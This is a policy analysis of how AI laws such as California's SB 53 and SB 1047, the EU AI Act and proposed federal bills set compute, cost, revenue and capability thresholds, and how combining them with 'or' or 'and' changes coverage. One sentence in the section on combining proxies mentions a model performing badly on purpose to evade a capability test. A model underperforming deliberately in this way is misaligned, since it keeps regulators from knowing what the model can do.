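SB 53 does not let any official change its compute threshold. The Department of Technology sends recommendations to the legislature each year, but a change requires a bill, and legislators are free to ignore the recommendations. BCLP's *From veto to victory*, another law firm's commentary, is therefore too optimistic when it says the review "ensures the regulation stays current". The commentary also quotes the March 2025 draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". SB 53's threshold falls short of that because only a new statute can change it.

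California considered letting officials update the definitions themselves. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust SB 53's definition of a developer and replaced it with the yearly report. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year by regulation, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. The agency could have changed the compute figures but not the minimum training cost of $100 million.

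The California Department of Technology stopped accepting public comments for its first report after June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before Anthropic's co-founder disclosed that some models had advanced the frontier using fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires the department to assess "recent evidence and developments", so it can still consider both events. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as this is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

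The department has to keep the term "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". No single compute figure can do this if some models at the frontier take less compute to train than some models behind it. In that case, the department would probably have to recommend another measure as well.

The review is also not meant to extend the law to weaker models that become dangerous. In SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

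### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A statute can include a proxy that adjusts over time without an amendment. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute. But someone would have had to establish how well such a 2024 model performed, using benchmarks that later models might all master.

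The final version dropped this test and instead required a model to have used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. While the May version guarded against missing capable models, the cost requirement would have narrowed the bill's coverage over time to avoid including too many cheap ones. If $100 million paid for 10^26 operations in 2024 and the price of computing halved every two years, the same sum would pay for 4 × 10^26 in 2028, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would cost too little to be covered.

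Lawmakers could also write a schedule into the statute, but they would have to predict the rate of change, and the history of MTOPS suggests that this is risky. Moore's law, as commonly stated, predicts that computing power for a given price doubles about every two years. If the 1991 limit of 195 MTOPS had grown at that rate, it would have reached about 4,400 by 2000. The government's actual figure that year was 85,000, about 19 times as high. Some of the difference may reflect a more relaxed export policy, but a schedule based on Moore's law would still have needed amending.

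### Definitions based on what is unknown

A definition based on how well regulators understand a model would also change without an amendment. *Legal Considerations* discusses the Toxic Substances Control Act as a precedent. Under the Act, a company needs a licence to manufacture a chemical that is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. The company can check the list without first determining whether the chemical is dangerous.

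Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 training operations partly to single out unfamiliar models. The most capable models of the time had taken no more than about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so a model above the threshold would have been new to regulators. By that reasoning, the threshold should have risen as larger models became familiar.

The approach used for chemicals is hard to apply to AI because a substance has a fixed composition, while developers change their models all the time. If every change to a model's weights counted as a new model, officials would have to review thousands of minor updates. Exempting minor updates would require somebody to decide when a model had changed enough to count as new, and a small amount of training can sometimes add a dangerous skill. *Legal Considerations* concludes that a regulator would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities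 or a set procedure for classifying models. The proxy might well be compute again, although officials would use it to find surprising models instead of dangerous ones.

### Loper Bright and the small electric motor

An agency's new definition also has to survive a challenge in court. American law on such challenges has changed since 2011, when the Department of Energy successfully defended its definition of "small electric motor." The department won under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, because the statute was ambiguous and the department's definition was a reasonable reading of it.

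The Supreme Court abolished this doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court hearing the same case today would probably compare the department's definition with the manufacturers' and choose the one more faithful to the statute. The department's expertise would help only as far as its reasoning persuaded the judges. The department could argue that its power to set efficiency standards for the motors implied a power to define them, but according to *Legal Considerations*, this would be less likely to succeed than the argument that won in 2011.

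Suppose Congress enacted the May 2024 test from SB 1047, and an agency announced that in 2027 a model trained with 10^25 operations could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. If the statute did not explicitly let the agency set that figure, a developer could ask a court to reject it. Congress can prevent this by clearly authorising the agency to define the term. But if the authorisation mentions only compute, the agency may be unable to switch to test results when compute stops working as a proxy.

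A very broad authorisation can be challenged under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Under this doctrine, courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great "economic or political significance" without clear authorisation from Congress. *Legal Considerations* imagines a licensing law under which the Commerce Department defines frontier models by compute for ten years. Developers then find a way to build highly capable systems with very little compute, so the compute definition no longer covers them, and the department adds a capability test. A court might hold that Congress had never clearly authorised such a large expansion of the licensing scheme.

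The related nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. In practice, Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. The Court kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. Still, a statute that clearly states its purpose and gives some guidance on what to measure would be safer under either test.

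These doctrines limit federal agencies, so a number that Congress itself writes into a statute is secure against this kind of challenge, but it is also hard to change.

### Flexibility, predictability and democratic control

Companies need some stability. A large training run can last months, and a developer that starts one below the threshold may be unable to comply if officials lower the threshold halfway through, for instance because the law requires security measures before training begins. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying each new threshold only to training runs that start after a certain date. This gives companies a reason to start runs before that date, but the date can be soon after the new threshold is announced.

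Democratic control is a stronger argument against leaving everything to an agency. The threshold determines which companies the law covers, so a legislature that delegates the choice without guidance lets unelected officials decide how far regulation reaches. A threshold set by statute has more legitimacy, but it usually takes longer to amend than one set by regulation, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks.

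The pressure to update a rule is also uneven, because companies have reason to complain when an outdated rule covers them unnecessarily but not when it misses them. American computer makers were losing business under the MTOPS limits, and the government raised the limits six times between 1994 and 2000. Nobody has a comparable commercial interest in lowering a threshold that misses dangerous models, so the gap may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Regular reviews help because they don't depend on complaints, although *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that agencies often treat them as a formality.

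The best compromise is probably for the legislature to state the purpose, explicitly authorise an agency to change both the number and the measure, and limit those changes. The case for this is strongest where crossing the threshold only requires a company to notify the government and test its model, because a mistaken figure then does little damage and officials can soon correct it. A power to block a model's release affects companies much more, so it makes sense for elected legislators to keep closer control over which models it covers.

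### Has any AI threshold changed?

As of December 2026, no government appears to have changed a compute threshold for AI models while it was in force. The Commission raised its indicative figure for general-purpose models tenfold between the draft and final versions of its guidelines. New York rewrote the scope of its RAISE Act before the law took effect. President Trump revoked the Biden order, including its thresholds. The 2023 chip rule replaced a measure already in use, but it regulates hardware exports, not AI models.

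California's Assembly Bill 1 would lower the state's compute threshold, and the Governor's November recommendations would expand the state's powers in other ways. The Department of Technology's first report on SB 53's definitions is due on January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the state register's entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none on file.

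## How can several proxies be combined, and what does each combination miss?

When a proxy starts to fail, lawmakers can change its threshold, replace it, or add another. Many AI rules already use more than one proxy. California's SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and the EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with criteria that officials apply case by case. The coverage of a combination depends mostly on whether the law joins its conditions with "or" or "and".

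### What "or" and "and" do

Suppose a regulator has two tests. Each flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones, either test alone would flag 70 dangerous models and 100 harmless ones. A law that covers models flagged by at least one test would miss fewer dangerous models, covering 91 of them, but it would also burden 190 harmless ones. A law that requires both flags would reduce the number of harmless models covered to 10, but it would cover just 49 of the dangerous ones.

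Proxies seldom fail independently. Training compute, training cost and the developer's revenue all tend to miss a small distilled model for the same reason: it was cheap to build. Adding a second proxy, so that meeting either one is enough, helps most if the second fails for different reasons than the first. For instance, a capability test can miss a model that performs badly on purpose, but its result doesn't depend on how much the model cost to build.

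### How SB 1047 went from "or" to "and"

The May 2024 text of SB 1047 covered any model that either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. Critics feared that the performance condition would gradually catch smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Senator Scott Wiener replaced it with a training cost above $100 million and changed the bill to cover only models that met both the cost and compute conditions. Inside Global Tech explains that the cost condition was meant to exclude models from small companies.

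Developers had to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own cheap chips could not claim a lower figure. The $100 million condition made little difference at first, because 10^26 operations cost roughly that much, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, the condition would already have exempted runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

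The two versions would have diverged quickly. The table assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, that the price of computing halves every two years, and that 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024.

| Year | May text: smallest run covered | Cost of that run | Final text: smallest run covered | Compute needed in 2024 for the same ability as the final text's smallest run |
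|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million | 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $310,000 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^28 |

The May text becomes more over-inclusive over time. By 2028 it would have covered a $310,000 training run that produced a model four years behind the frontier. The final text instead becomes more under-inclusive, and by 2028 it could exempt a model far more capable than anything from 2024.

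The state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. Raising the compute threshold would have narrowed the law, but lowering it would have had almost no effect, because smaller runs would still have failed the cost condition. On the table's assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations would cost only $2.5 million in 2028.

The critics' objection to the May text had some merit. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, calls this one of the bill's most controversial provisions. It is a heavy requirement for a developer who has spent $310,000 on a model with 2024-level abilities. But legislators could have kept the "or" and let the agency raise the performance threshold as officials learned what models at the 2024 level could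 do. This would have limited the growth in needless coverage without exempting every cheap model.

### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

After the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, according to what they measure:

- the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, including training compute
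- the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users

American law outside AI has examples of most of these. The partial exemption from keeping workplace injury records for businesses with ten or fewer employees is like a developer threshold. The limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products is like a model threshold, because a laboratory tests the product.

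By the report's reasoning, a law meant to protect startups can exempt small businesses, while one meant to prevent misuse should use test results for the relevant abilities. A law also cannot easily regulate how developers handle training data if they learn only after release that it covers them. Outsiders should be able to check who is covered, because companies may not comply if they alone decide whether a rule applies to them. The report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

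It warns against ordinary measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI have few employees for companies of their importance. A size threshold can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

The report also says that lawmakers should not use compute alone. Models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of compute, and compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. Distillation and synthetic data also make it harder to count. If lawmakers do use compute, the report recommends it as a first filter. It calls risk evaluations and measures of impact promising, but says that evaluators still have to agree on which tests to trust, and that developers of open models may not know how people use them.

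SB 53, which passed three months later, only partly followed this advice. Its main duties depend on gross revenue as well as compute, but gross revenue measures the size of the whole company, including any business unrelated to AI. A model below the compute threshold is not covered, whatever its test results or impact.

### Designation as a backstop

In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, which adds an "or" condition based on judgement instead of a number. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists, and it can consider how much money, time or energy the training took.

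Since companies above the threshold can also argue their way out, the compute figure only sets the starting position.

Designation handles unexpected techniques better than a list of techniques does, because an official can designate a model regardless of how it was built. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS observes that this would have missed small, powerful models built in other ways.

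Letting an agency regulate developers below the threshold makes the law less predictable, because those developers cannot be sure that they will stay outside it. A badly run agency could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. California considered only a weak version. A clause dropped from SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, became dangerous, but regulating them would still have required a new law.

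### Five invented models

The following models are invented, but each represents a case that AI laws have to deal with. Suppose that all except the weather model are dangerous enough to justify regulation.

- The flagship is a chatbot trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its developer earns $20 billion a year from AI and spends $10 billion on AI research.
- The lean model outperforms the flagship but took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has never trained anything larger, earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $1.5 billion on AI research.
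- The distilled model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A company with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue trained it on the flagship's outputs and published the weights. It finds software flaws almost as well as the flagship does.
- The weather model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and can only forecast the weather. Its developer earns $600 million a year from AI forecasts and spends $300 million on AI research.
- The internal model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is better at hacking than anything on sale. It belongs to a laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $2 billion, which uses it only for its own research.

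The table applies four rules to them. One is the federal rule that Anthropic (2026) proposed, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Another is a simple spending rule, which covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Invented model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | $1 billion spending rule |
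|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lean model | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Distilled model | Missed unless designated | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Weather model | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Covered needlessly | Rightly left out |
| Internal model | Doubtful | Mostly missed | Covered | Covered |

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it misses the lean model, which is capable but uses less compute. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with compute below that threshold are real examples. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53.

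The AI Act excludes the weather model because it is not general-purpose, and SB 53 excludes it for the similar reason that it is not a foundation model. Anthropic's two criteria do not include generality. A legislature could add a generality requirement, but that might also exclude a model trained only on DNA sequences, which could be much more dangerous than a weather model. To cover the DNA model, the law would need a separate "or" condition for biological models, like the one in President Biden's order.

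The internal model shows that a condition's effect depends on where the law places it. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to the heavier duties, so the laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 draft in Congress that put a revenue threshold into the definition of "frontier developer", which would presumably have freed the laboratory from even the incident reports. Anthropic's proposal covers the laboratory because a company can qualify through research spending instead of revenue. Its proposed risk reports would also have to include any internal model that is "substantially riskier" than those the company offers to customers. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that they cover an internal model.

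Such models exist. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published results in December 2026 for three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model was well ahead of its best public model. Unlike the invented laboratory, Anthropic has enough revenue to fall under SB 53's heavier duties.

The spending rule does best in the table, but only because of the budgets chosen here. If the lean model's developer earned $50 million and spent $600 million, the EU's rule would be the only one of the four to cover it. A spending rule this simple would also cover a social network that spent $2 billion on AI for choosing advertisements. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal set thresholds of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land. The 2026 version raised the revenue figure and added the compute condition,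 which would exclude the social network unless it also trained a very large model.

No fixed threshold in the table covers the distilled model. Michigan's HB 4668, which is aimed at cheap models, would miss it too. The bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, which reportedly cost $6 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the distilled model would cost about $1.4 million. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many harmless models, so the realistic options are designation and a capability test, both of which would have to come before the developer published the weights.

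### Matching the proxy to the duty

The number of harmless models a law can reasonably cover depends on what it requires of their developers. Let *c* be the loss from imposing a duty on a harmless model, and *g* the net gain from imposing it on a dangerous one. The duty is worth imposing on a group of models if the share that is dangerous is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*).

Suppose a safety report costs $200,000, and a report on a dangerous model prevents $20 million of harm on average, after costs. Requiring reports is then worthwhile if just 1% of the covered models are dangerous. If banning a harmless model wastes $500 million and banning a dangerous one gains $1 billion, a ban is worthwhile only if at least a third of the banned models are dangerous. Nobody can estimate these amounts well, but a ban will nearly always need a much more accurate proxy than a reporting requirement does.

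In the two-test example, about 32% of the models covered by the "or" rule are dangerous, which is easily enough to justify a report but slightly too low for the ban. Under the "and" rule, the share is 83%. The "and" rule misses 51 dangerous models, but the "or" rule would still require reports on 42 of them, giving officials a chance to examine them. A law can therefore use the "or" rule for reports and the "and" rule for bans.

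Handling reports also takes government money and attention. The California Report warns that overly broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. It cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost a federal agency billions of dollars over ten years. This is a good reason to define reportable events narrowly, but a weaker reason to keep the number of covered models low. According to CSIS, Epoch AI had counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 as of May 2026. These are outside estimates, but a competent office could handle several times as many models.

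By this reasoning, SB 53's compute threshold is too high for a law that mostly requires reports. The law's revenue condition is easier to defend, since it applies only to the more expensive duties. A narrow scope made more sense for SB 1047, which would have required much more of developers.

A vague proxy can also be tolerable if it triggers only a light duty. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by capability and require companies to give the federal government access to them. According to King & Spalding, companies would not need approval before release or have to fix problems found in testing. If officials misjudged a model's capability, the usual result would be an unnecessary test.

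The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October ties its strictest measure to risk itself. The government could block a release only if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The federal court deciding the case would not defer to the Commerce Department or to outside evaluators. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but that the bill does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

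Requiring strong evidence before a ban is reasonable, but risk estimates are so unreliable that a court might never order one.

A temporary hold would be easier to justify than a ban. Anthropic's June framework mentions one as an option. An agency could act at once against an imminent catastrophic risk, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. If a 30-day hold wasted $40 million on a harmless model and gained $360 million on a dangerous one, it would be worth imposing if more than one in ten covered models were dangerous. The "or" rule in the example easily meets that standard, and officials could use the 30 days to run the tests that a ban would require.
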